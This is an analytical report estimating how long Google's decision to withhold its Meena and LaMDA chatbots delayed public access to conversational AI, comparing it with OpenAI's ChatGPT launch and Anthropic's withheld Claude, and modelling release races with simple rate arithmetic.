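# When a technology leader holds back and a smaller rival releases

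## The question and how to measure a delay

A company that leads in a technology sometimes holds back a product it could release. It may fear misuse, damage to its reputation if the product fails, or lost sales of its existing products. If other firms can build something similar, a rival with less to lose may release its own version, and the public then gets the technology from a different supplier, perhaps later. The length of the delay depends on what every other capable firm would have done, which can rarely be worked out from release dates alone.

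The best-known case involves Google and OpenAI. In January 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) introduced Meena, a Google chatbot that could converse on almost any subject, and gave safety and bias as reasons for not releasing a demo to outsiders. Most people first encountered the technology through ChatGPT, which OpenAI, a smaller company, launched on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT had 100 million users by January 2023, according to estimates in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

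The two events are thirty-four months apart, but Google's caution did not necessarily delay chatbots by that long. Meena may have been too weak to count as the same product. Google might have needed until 2022 to finish a better one even if it had been eager to launch, and a third company might have released one first.

### Terms

The *incumbent* is the established firm that leads in a technology or in the market the technology would disrupt. An *entrant* is a firm or group with less to lose in that market, whether or not it is new. *Restraint* is a decision to withhold something the actor could release, or to release it only narrowly, whether for safety, reputation or profit. A firm whose product does not yet work is not exercising restraint, though the two can look alike from outside.

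*Capability lag* is the time between the leader being able to make a product and a rival being able to make a comparable one. A rival's product is comparable if it is an *adequate substitute*, meaning it is good enough for the use in question, even if it is not equal in every respect. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of AI release decisions, defines an adequate substitute in terms of a specified capability. For example, one AI model may be an adequate substitute for another for finding flaws in software, but not for carrying out a whole intrusion unaided.

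The lag can be several times longer by one standard than by another. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, traces what followed GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI published in May 2020. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. But it took 23 months for Meta to produce OPT-175B, a model as good as GPT-3 whose trained parameters outside researchers could obtain on request. The seven-month figure is the right one for comparing the strongest laboratories, while researchers who want their own copy of a model should be studied using the 23-month figure. Outsiders could not have observed the shorter lag at the time, because Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher for nine months.

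This report is about the *delay from restraint*, which is the date the public first got a comparable product minus the date it would have got one if the incumbent had not held back.

### The earliest release

A product reaches the public when the first actor able and willing to release it does so. Suppose the leader would release in month 0 and the next rival in month 9. If the leader holds back, the product arrives in month 9, so holding back delays it by nine months at most. The delay is shorter if the leader relents in month 4, or if a firm that nobody was watching releases in month 5.

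The delay depends on the rival's willingness to release as much as on its ability. The rival in the example might have had a working product in month 2 and hesitated for seven months. The capability lag would then be two months and the delay nine, with seven of those nine months due to the rival's own restraint.

The economics of invention uses the same subtraction to measure time gained rather than time lost. *Distributional Competition* (2026) contrasts the winner of a patent race, who values the whole prize, with a social planner, who values only how much sooner the discovery came than it would have from a rival. A leader that holds back gives up that same interval, which may be short even if the product is very valuable.

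Release dates are seldom known in advance, so a probabilistic version is more useful. It assumes that each actor releases at a constant average rate, independently of the others. A rate of 0.5 per year, for example, means an average wait of two years. The chance that somebody releases on any given day is nearly the sum of the separate chances, so the rates add. The expected wait for the first release is 1 divided by the sum of the rates.

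Economists have used this arithmetic for decades. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) restates the patent-race models that Loury published in 1979 and Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980, in which a firm's investment sets its constant rate of discovery. Commey applies the same arithmetic to AI models that a developer withholds, but adds up routes as well as rivals, so each extra route shortens the expected wait. The routes are independent development, theft, leaks, training on a hosted model's outputs, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by competitors.

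If a leader releases at a rate of 1 per year and two rivals each release at 0.5, the total rate is 2 per year and the expected wait for a release is six months. Without the leader, the total rate falls to 1 per year and the expected wait rises to twelve months.

| Rivals, each at 0.5 per year | Expected wait with the leader | Expected wait without the leader | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 months | 24.0 months | 16.0 months |
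| 2 | 6.0 months | 12.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 10 | 2.0 months | 2.4 months | 0.4 months |

With ten rivals, the leader's restraint causes an expected delay of only about twelve days, although the leader is still twice as fast as any one of them. If L is the leader's rate and R is the rivals' combined rate, the expected delay is 1/R − 1/(L + R), which equals L/(L + R) multiplied by 1/R. The first factor is the leader's chance of being first, because each contestant's chance of winning a race of this kind is its share of the total rate. The textbook chapter *Exponential Distributions* sets out this standard result. The second factor is the expected wait until the first rival finishes. With two rivals, the leader would have been first half the time and the wait is twelve months, so the expected delay is six months. With ten, the leader would have been first one time in six and the wait is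 2.4 months, so the expected delay is 0.4 months, or about twelve days.

At the other extreme, if R is zero, the wait without the leader never ends. An actor gets close to this case by controlling a chokepoint, something every rival needs, such as a patent or a licence.

### Why real cases depart from the formula

Constant rates imply that a rival who has worked for a year is no closer to release than one who began yesterday. That is untrue of most engineering projects, and the fixed-date example is a better guide when rivals' schedules are visible.

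Independence is the more serious assumption. Commey acknowledges that the model excludes common shocks and that its actors neither compete for scarce inputs nor learn from one another. In practice, shared obstacles are common. Rethink Priorities found that access to computing power was the main factor holding back models like GPT-3. If ten rivals will all release once the same chips become affordable, they behave like a single rival, and the table's 16-month delay applies. Counting competitors can therefore make restraint look more futile than it is.

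Other links run from the leader to its rivals, and these mostly shorten the lag. Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design that many people cite as key to today's chatbots (Business Insider, 2023). A publication can help rivals even when it doesn't explain how to reproduce the result. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) discusses an earlier model by Choi in which nobody knows how hard a problem is, so one firm's early success helps its opponent by revealing that the problem is easier than feared. By Cottier's account, something similar happened with GPT-3. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but they weren't convinced that very large language models would be so useful. In a companion post, *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier guesses that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up their work by six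 months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months, but says he could not separate the effects of the paper, the publicity and inside information. A leader that describes a product in public and then withholds it has already given up the part of its lead that came from rivals' doubts.

Departing staff can carry the rest to a rival. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who helped create Google's later chatbot LaMDA, left in 2021 after the company reportedly rebuffed their attempts to release a chatbot, according to NBC Chicago. They founded Character.ai and opened a test version of its chatbot to the public in September 2022, as The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* reported. If the refusal was why they left, Google's restraint raised a rival's rate of release, an effect the formula cannot represent.

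Hidden demand has the opposite effect. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Forbes that nobody at the company had been very enthusiastic about ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). The highest guess in an employee betting pool on first-week users was 100,000, according to an account in an earlier post by Willison, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has also said that the sudden public interest surprised his company (Business Insider, 2024). Such a release gives every rival a reason to hurry when they had little reason before. How quickly competitors follow a successful launch is therefore poor evidence of how soon they would have launched without it, and anyone who puts that speed into the formula will underestimate the delay.

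Rivals may also change their plans because they expect the leader to move or hold back. Several of the race models that *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reviews centre on this possibility.

### Three dates

Measuring a delay requires three dates: when the incumbent could have released the product, when an entrant released one, and when the public would have got the product if the incumbent had not held back.

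Insiders can disagree about when the incumbent could have released its product. Shazeer has said that Google had much of the technology ready years before ChatGPT. Pichai said in October 2025 that Google's chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT appeared and that the company would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. By his account, Google had little finished product to hold back. But he also judged readiness by whether people would have accepted such a product from Google, which depends on reputation as well as engineering. Both men have an interest in having their own version accepted.

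The entrant's release date is easier to find, once it is clear what counts as a release. If Character.ai is an adequate substitute for Google's chatbot, the public first had access in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. A release can also happen in stages. Commey recommends recording four dates for each AI model: when it is announced, when access starts through the developer's own service, when its parameters are published, and when a given group of users can actually run it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model and offered hosted access on 16 July 2026, then published the parameters eleven days later. It recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run them, so a small hospital may still be unable to run the model itself.

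Any date for when the public would otherwise have got the product is an estimate, because it depends on events that did not happen. The actual events also nearly went differently. According to the Forbes report that Willison quotes, OpenAI decided in autumn 2022 to shelve its chatbot, then reversed the decision in November after other projects failed to catch on internally.

Cottier's attempt to date GPT-3's arrival in a world where OpenAI had not moved early shows how wide the uncertainty is. It is the mirror image of a case of restraint, since OpenAI did publish, but the missing date is of the same kind. Cottier used three methods:

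- The average trend in the computing power that developers used for training pointed to June 2022. Cottier gave this a weight of 30%, because experts would have expected the largest model of the day to run ahead of the average.
- The same trend, with an allowance for a model that used ten times the average, pointed to July 2020. This got 50%.
- A researcher who had trained large models remarked that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early, which pointed to May 2021. As an offhand comment from one person, it got 20%.

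The weighted result was 11 months after the real publication date, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. Cottier adds that the interval should probably be wider, because two of the methods rely on the same data. The three answers span almost two years, and the weights used to combine them are one person's judgement. This is still better than relying on a single remembered date, because a reader who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate the result.

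Current measurements do not remove the difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the leading models with freely downloadable parameters performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier on tests of hacking skill. Commey points out that a gap between release dates is not the time a particular actor needs to obtain a substitute, and lists that time among six quantities that nobody has yet measured.

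### Arrival, supplier and safeguards

Restraint can do more than delay a technology's arrival. Rethink Priorities separates the effect of spreading knowledge on when advanced AI arrives from its effects on who leads, by how much, and how many others are still competing. An incumbent that holds back could lose the market to an entrant without changing the arrival date.

Holding back can also change the terms on which people get the product. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can monitor use and withdraw access, but once it publishes the model's parameters for download, it cannot recall the copies. Suppose an incumbent would have offered a monitored service in month 0 but held back, and the public's first version is an entrant's downloadable model in month 9. The delay is nine months, but from then on nobody can withdraw the product. If the incumbent would have released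 the downloadable model and the entrant offered the monitored service, the same nine-month delay would result in more control over the product.

The delay may also differ between groups. In Commey's baseline, which uses illustrative rather than measured numbers, well-resourced attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and ordinary defenders at 0.70. The attackers then wait 1.05 years on average and the defenders 1.43, so withholding the model delays the defenders about four and a half months longer than the attackers it was meant to stop. Commey does not conclude that the developer should release the model, because open release would also equip casual attackers who have no other way to get the capability.

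## Google's unreleased chatbots, 2020 to 2022

Google's chatbot began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who joined the company in 2016 and built it in the part of the week that Google let employees spend on their own ideas. He got few staff and recruited colleagues who neglected their day jobs to help, according to remarks by Noam Shazeer in Business Insider. The project produced two systems, Meena and LaMDA. Google described both publicly and eventually let some outsiders try LaMDA.

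### Meena

Meena was a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. To answer a message, it generated 20 candidate replies and returned the one it assigned the highest probability.

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested Meena by having crowd workers chat with it about anything they liked, in about 100 conversations of 14 to 28 turns. The workers marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it could follow almost any remark. The workers judged specificity as well because a program that replied only "I don't know" or "ok" made sense 70% of the time. The final score was the average of the two percentages.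 Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for each of the two best existing chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot.

These scores mostly measured small talk. The researchers acknowledged that the conversations may have been too short to reach deeper topics, and that a second test, with fixed prompts, left out factual questions and basic arithmetic. The 79% score came from a version with two filters, one for potentially toxic replies and one for repetition, which had spoiled about a third of conversations with the basic model. Meena was clearly ahead of other chatbots, but the tests don't show that it could have done what people later used ChatGPT for.

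People outside Google could read transcripts of Meena's conversations but could not chat with it. Adiwardana and Luong said Google was considering publishing the trained model "in the coming months" to help research. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reported in early 2023 that the team wanted at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of its text generator GPT-2 to researchers. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, said Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* reported that Google launched Meena internally but later discontinued it.

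### LaMDA

Shazeer, who had helped develop the Transformer, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it at the company's annual conference by playing two recorded conversations, in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. The audience could not try it. In the announcement post, *LaMDA*, Google warned that such models can absorb bias, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information. It said the most important question about the technology was whether it complied with the company's AI Principles, a set of commitments from 2018.

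Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, published the details the following January. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and Google had trained it on nearly 40 times as many words. The system worked in several steps:

- It generated several candidate replies.
- It predicted how safe each reply was and discarded those below a threshold.
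- It ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were, with three times as much weight on sense as on each of the other two.
- It checked factual claims by sending queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, then rewrote the reply if necessary.

In one example, LaMDA's first draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, LaMDA replaced the claim with a sourced fact about her training in Japanese flower arrangement.

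The researchers scored quality, safety and *groundedness*, which measures how often authoritative sources support the replies that make claims about the world. LaMDA made sense in 92.3% of its replies, but its groundedness was 73.2%. Some of the claims that raters could not trace to a known source may have been true, but a user would have had no easy way to tell. People with access to the same search tools scored far higher on groundedness.

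To test safety, the researchers used 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad replies. Extra training improved the results, but they stayed below human level. The researchers acknowledged that their testers mostly found common problems and missed rare ones. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies would probably not appear in a test of that size, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service that sends a million replies a day. The paper described LaMDA as far from finished, but as a recipe from which Google could eventually make production-ready versions.

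### AI Test Kitchen

By May 2022, Google had opened LaMDA to "thousands of Googlers", Pichai (2022) told that year's conference. He introduced an improved model, LaMDA 2, and AI Test Kitchen, an app that would let outsiders try the model. BigDATAwire reported that the app was then available only inside Google.

Google may have considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference. The claim comes from Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired that year after he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient. He told Fox Business that executives dropped the idea because his claims were causing controversy inside the company. Lemoine was in dispute with Google, so his account is weak evidence on its own. If he is right, some managers thought LaMDA was fit to release in some form about six months before ChatGPT came out.

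Google began giving the public access to AI Test Kitchen on 25 August 2022, admitting small groups of people in the United States who had requested it through a web page, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Android users came first, and iPhone users were to follow within weeks, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. In October, Google began a gradual rollout in New Zealand. This was *gated access*, meaning that the developer releases a product to selected users or through a waiting list and can withdraw it.

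Even the people Google admitted could not use LaMDA freely. Google (2022) described three demos. In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA described it. "List It" broke a goal into smaller tasks. "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" allowed open conversation about dogs, and LaMDA returned to dogs if the user changed the subject. Google had also hired product experts to attack the system. They found that it stereotyped people by gender or culture and sometimes failed to distinguish harmless prompts from hostile ones. Google added filters, which it said had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

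Google therefore released LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, but not as a general chatbot. Someone who wanted help with a letter or code could not have used AI Test Kitchen instead of ChatGPT.

### The reasons for holding back

Before ChatGPT appeared, Google's public explanations for holding back its chatbots were about bad output. The January 2020 post cited safety and bias. In May 2022, Pichai warned that LaMDA might still give inaccurate, inappropriate or offensive replies, and said significant challenges remained before such models could be useful.

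Executives spoke most plainly about reputation in December 2022, when ChatGPT was already popular. At a staff meeting, an employee asked whether keeping LaMDA from the public had been a "missed opportunity", according to Entrepreneur. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, answered that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup if it gave people wrong information, and had to move more conservatively. Pichai and Dean both said that mistakes could damage the brand, Gizmodo reported. Dean also said that conversational AI met a real need, according to 9to5Google (2022).

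The executives who made these remarks were explaining a decision that had begun to look damaging. But they were speaking to their own staff, and "we have more to lose" is a more believable reason than safety because it is less flattering.

Nemade's account also puts reputation first. In October 2023, he told Kantrowitz in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that public relations was always on leaders' minds. He also pointed to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to produce statements supporting Hitler. Nemade had earlier said that Google's leaders rejected Meena on grounds of safety and fairness. The two accounts are compatible, since safety and fairness were the leaders' stated reasons and reputation was his view of what worried them. However, he worked on the chatbot only until 2020, so he is a better witness on Meena than on the LaMDA of 2022.

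Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company in October 2023 that Google had held back its chatbots because they gave false and toxic answers. He said Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users. Fortune (2023) observed that his modesty contradicted how Google described its AI almost everywhere else, including to investors. Raghavan was defending the company in court, but the test results from January 2022 support his claim about false answers.

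A chatbot could have hurt Google's search business by giving wrong answers, which might have damaged people's trust in its search results, or by giving good ones, which might have replaced searches and the advertising beside them. Current and former employees told Fox Business that executives worried about the risk that public demos posed to the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Their account fits a fear of wrong answers better than a fear of replacement. 9to5Google noted that outsiders made the argument about replacement, and De Freitas and Shazeer had told colleagues that chatbots would transform search. But none of these accounts shows an executive refusing a release to protect advertising from a better product.

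The evidence that running costs held Google back is weaker still and comes from the system's design. Before its final training, LaMDA generated 16 candidate replies for each one it returned, and the finished system could add several rounds of searching and rewriting. A free public service with this design would have been expensive to run, but that doesn't show that expense influenced Google's decision.

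### Telling the motives apart

"Safety" and "quality" overlap because a false answer can be a product defect, such as an invented restaurant, or a danger, such as an invented drug dose. Thoppilan and colleagues measured safety and groundedness separately, but Raghavan treated both as matters of responsibility. Either kind of failure could also have embarrassed Google and made people trust its search engine less.

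The kinds of release that Google refused are better evidence of its motives than its explanations are. De Freitas and Shazeer asked the company to let outside researchers use the chatbot. Fear of harmful or embarrassing output explains the refusal better than expense or lost advertising does, because a small trial would have cost little and taken almost no searches from Google. The same fear explains why Google restricted AI Test Kitchen by subject. If cost had been the only concern, limiting the number of users would have been enough.

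Google's behaviour after ChatGPT's release suggests that it wasn't holding its chatbots to a fixed safety standard. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. It told Fox Business that it often reassesses the conditions for a release, and that with so much excitement about the technology, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google also said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, but the excitement was more recent.

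This change is still compatible with a sincere concern for safety, because withholding Bard prevented less harm once people could get similar answers from ChatGPT. The risk to Google's reputation had probably fallen too, because the public had seen another company's chatbot make mistakes. Waiting also now meant losing ground to a rival. The evidence suggests that Google had held back mainly because it feared bad answers under its name, but it can't show how much of that fear was for users and how much was for the company.

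### Pichai's later accounts

Pichai has since described the decision in two ways. In October 2025 he said the chatbot was unfinished and probably a few months from launch. In April 2026 he said that Google chose to delay because of safety concerns and that LaMDA was unreliable, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

Both accounts are consistent with his warning in May 2022 about inaccurate and offensive replies, which shows that he did not invent the problems afterwards. If LaMDA was unfinished, Google's caution delayed public access by a few months at most, but the delay could have been longer if Google chose to wait. Nemade disputes that a launch was near and is convinced that Google would have kept the technology to itself if OpenAI had not forced it to act.

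Sources also disagree about how good LaMDA was compared with ChatGPT. Kantrowitz describes it as equal and perhaps better, and ITPro reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, has called it "ChatGPT before ChatGPT". A Google spokesman, however, stressed the gap between a research prototype and a reliable product. The internal comparisons that CNBC saw in January 2023 were a handful of examples. In these, LaMDA solved a riddle that ChatGPT got wrong, and ChatGPT wrote a longer and more detailed film scene. They don't establish what LaMDA could do before ChatGPT's launch.

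### How the technology got out

Google withheld its chatbots but published much of what a rival needed to build one. The Meena paper gave the model's size, design and training data. It also reported that the better a model was at predicting the next word, the higher people rated its conversation. This suggested that a rival could improve a chatbot by training a better predictor, without writing elaborate rules for dialogue. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented on a draft, according to the paper's acknowledgements, so at least one senior person there knew of the work before publication.

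The LaMDA paper came next, ten months before ChatGPT. It showed that a small amount of human feedback, less than 0.001% as much data as the main training used, could make a chatbot better and safer. Neither paper proves that OpenAI depended on Google's results. OpenAI had its own language models, and the LaMDA paper cited OpenAI's work on a system that searched the web to answer questions.

Google could have published these papers and released the chatbots as well, so its restraint did not cause the publications. That restraint does seem to have contributed to the departure of De Freitas and Shazeer. From 2020 they looked for ways to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, a voice assistant with more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not approve a public demo. When the two men prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not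 promise to release the chatbot, according to people who spoke to Fox Business.

They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. They had told colleagues they were frustrated that they couldn't get the chatbot to the public, and Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". His statement supports the view that Google's refusal drove them out, although founders also have financial reasons to start a company. The company began publicly testing its chatbot, Character.ai, about ten months after it was incorporated.

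## OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT and the length of the delay

OpenAI had a working chatbot for months before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and had set the project aside for part of that autumn. Its reasons for changing course affect any estimate of how long Google's caution delayed chatbots. The public might have waited well into 2023 if the release date was partly an accident, but the delay could not have been much longer than it was if ChatGPT was bound to appear at about that time.

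### The chatbot that OpenAI set aside

GPT-3 was powerful but hard to direct. It continued whatever text a user typed, so a question might produce more questions instead of an answer. OpenAI therefore trained versions that followed instructions and sold software developers access to them. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a team began building a chatbot in early 2022 as another way to improve the models. The team expected conversations with people to provide constant feedback on which replies were good.

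The chatbot was based on GPT-3.5, a model that finished training in early 2022. OpenAI (2022) described how it turned this model into ChatGPT:

- Human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them.
- Trainers ranked several alternative replies to the same message from best to worst.
- OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies.
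- OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that scored highly, and repeated the process several times.

This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Free Press Journal, Pichai said in April 2026 that LaMDA had not had enough of it when ChatGPT appeared. If so, LaMDA lacked, among other things, training that Google could have given it.

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work, told Manke in an interview for the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and family members had tested the chatbot. They liked it, but "no one really raved about it". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Kahn that testers weren't sure what to talk to it about.

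Staff also had a much stronger model to work with, GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that its early versions were occasionally amazing but clearly unreliable, and that people "forgot about chat for a little while". OpenAI turned to chatbots that would act as experts for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. Nolan, in *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'*, cites a Forbes report that OpenAI made ChatGPT a lower priority around the time the image generator Stable Diffusion, released in August, became popular.

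OpenAI was therefore also holding back a product it could have released. It seems to have done so mainly because it doubted that anyone would want the product, whereas Google feared what its chatbot might say.

### The order to ship

The following account relies largely on unnamed sources. In June 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had two related projects in 2022. Some employees were building a "super-assistant" on the company's most advanced models, while Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. Officials considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

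In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard a rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic was already a rival, founded by former OpenAI employees who had left in late 2020. Altman told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". The report, republished by Inside Retail, attributes the March plan and Altman's order to four people familiar with the matter.

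Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) also traces the launch to a rumour about Anthropic. Hao and Reuters may have interviewed some of the same people, so the book is not necessarily independent confirmation.

OpenAI's leaders gave a different explanation soon after the launch. Brockman told Kahn that when the expert chatbots ran into trouble, the company released ChatGPT almost as a last resort. Kahn also noted that OpenAI was raising a large sum from investors at the time, which might have given it a reason to show off a product, but OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence.

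These explanations can all be partly true. The failure of the expert chatbots explains why OpenAI returned to the chat model, but not why it hurried. A rumour about a competitor does explain the hurry, and OpenAI had little reason to volunteer, just after launching a hit, that it had rushed to beat a rival. On the present evidence, the rumour is the best explanation of why ChatGPT came out in November and not the following spring, though the case would be stronger if a named participant confirmed it.

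OpenAI could meet a two-week deadline because the chat model already existed. It released ChatGPT for free as a "research preview" and asked users to report bad answers. Altman called it "an early demo" in his announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it.

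OpenAI knew that ChatGPT had the fault that worried Google. In its launch post, it warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and acknowledged that the chatbot would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. But OpenAI had less to lose from embarrassing mistakes. Documents obtained by Fortune projected its 2022 revenue at just under $30 million, about a ten-thousandth of the revenue of Google's parent company. OpenAI also called ChatGPT a "research preview" so that users would expect mistakes. Google later similarly introduced its own chatbot, Bard, as an "experimental" service.

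### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Anthropic was holding back a chatbot too. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments", according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company also said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in the field.

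Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the decision more dramatically in February 2026. He said the company was "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and called the choice "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, but both come from Anthropic and date from after ChatGPT's success. Few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular, so Anthropic probably didn't know at the time how much it was giving up.

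If the Reuters account is right, OpenAI was responding to what it thought Anthropic was about to do, and Anthropic's restraint failed to prevent the race that Amodei says he feared. Anthropic's decision to wait could have reassured OpenAI only if OpenAI had known about it and believed it. If Anthropic had no release planned in November, OpenAI was hurrying to beat a launch that was not imminent. The rumour may still have been partly right, since Anthropic had a working model and launched Claude a few months later.

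Anthropic's restraint was also conditional. In March 2023 it said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. ChatGPT had helped narrow that gap, so Claude's release date is poor evidence of when Anthropic would have released it if OpenAI had also waited.

### Other public chatbots of 2022

People outside the laboratories could already try several systems based on large language models before ChatGPT came out. Besides Google's AI Test Kitchen, there were three notable ones:

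- Meta, the owner of Facebook, opened BlenderBot 3 to users in the United States on 5 August. The chatbot could search the internet. Within days, journalists got it to repeat false claims about the 2020 presidential election and antisemitic conspiracy theories, and to criticise Meta's own chief executive. Meta left it online and defended public testing as a way to improve such systems.
- Character.ai, De Freitas and Shazeer's chatbot, opened for public testing in September. Users talked to imitations of celebrities and fictional characters, or made their own, and a notice reminded them that the replies were invented. It gained a following, mostly as entertainment.
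- Meta released Galactica on 15 November. This was a text generator for scientists, which could summarise research or write an encyclopedia-style article. Scientists quickly showed that it produced authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta took down the public demo after three days.

ChatGPT's greater success probably had more to do with the range of things it could do than with its accuracy, since it also invented facts. Kahn described how, on the first day, users got it to debug code, write a cookie recipe, draft a television script and do homework. Character.ai and BlenderBot 3 were mainly for conversation, and Galactica was for science. Similarly, Schulman told Patel that Google's Meena and LaMDA were very good at chat, but that the examples in Google's papers were mostly for fun, with the model playing a character. He said such a chatbot could not have helped him rewrite his code.

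Access also mattered, because anyone who signed up could use ChatGPT for free, while Meta limited BlenderBot 3 to one country and Google limited AI Test Kitchen to a few people and topics. Schulman told Manke that ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality and perhaps made things up slightly less often. He also thought its popularity was self-reinforcing, because users taught one another what it could do.

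Schulman offered these reasons afterward, and ChatGPT's popularity had surprised him. An equally good chatbot could perhaps have come out a few months earlier and attracted little attention. It is therefore better to measure the delay using the date when the public could first use a comparable product than the date when millions started using one.

### How long Google's restraint delayed chatbots

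The table counts back from ChatGPT's launch to several dates on which Google might have released a chatbot.

| When Google might have released a chatbot | Months before ChatGPT | Was there a usable product? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020, when it described Meena | 34 | No, except for small talk |
| May 2021, when it announced LaMDA | 18 | Unproven; the public saw only recorded conversations |
| May 2022, when it presented LaMDA 2 | 6 to 7 | Possibly; thousands of employees had access to LaMDA |
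| August 2022, when it opened AI Test Kitchen | 3 | Yes, but only for three narrow demos |
| Early 2023 or later, by Pichai's account | 0 | Not by November 2022 |

The 34-month figure is the least believable, because releasing Meena would have given the public an amusing program that could not write an essay or explain code.

The 18-month figure depends on what people wanted to use LaMDA for. For entertainment, LaMDA may have been good enough in 2021. In that case, the delay lasted at most 16 months, because Character.ai provided a substitute in September 2022. For factual questions and practical tasks, LaMDA was still weak in January 2022, as its groundedness score showed.

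The three-month figure has the opposite problem. Google was already being cautious when it decided how to build and restrict AI Test Kitchen, so the opening date reflects that caution. If Google had wanted to launch a chatbot, it would have assigned more people to the project, gathered more feedback and probably finished earlier. Its reluctance to release a chatbot may therefore have slowed the work needed to make one fit for release.

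OpenAI's timetable provides a rough way to allow for this. Its team took about ten months from starting the chat project to releasing it publicly, including the time it was shelved. If Google had started similar work when it published the LaMDA paper in January 2022, and worked at the same speed, it would have finished about when OpenAI did, so its restraint would have caused no delay. If it had started when it announced LaMDA in May 2021, it would have finished around March 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT's release.

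This puts the delay for a general-purpose chatbot between zero and eight months. The range assumes that LaMDA was as good a starting point as GPT-3.5, which is uncertain, and that Google could have moved as quickly as OpenAI, a company of about 300 people. If Google could have moved faster, the delay may have been longer. But for the delay to exceed a year, Google would have needed a comparable chatbot by November 2021, before OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT. That is possible, given Google's resources, but little in the public record supports it.

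### If OpenAI had waited

If Google had behaved exactly as it did but OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November, the public would have waited until the next release.

| Possible next release | Months after 30 November 2022 | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's assistant with GPT-4, March 2023 | 3 to 4 | OpenAI had only considered the plan |
| Google's Bard, on its real date of 21 March 2023 | Nearly 4 | ChatGPT made Google hurry |
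| Google's chatbot, by Pichai's first estimate | "A few" | He gave it three years later |
| Inflection's Pi, on its real date of May 2023 | 5 | It followed ChatGPT's success |
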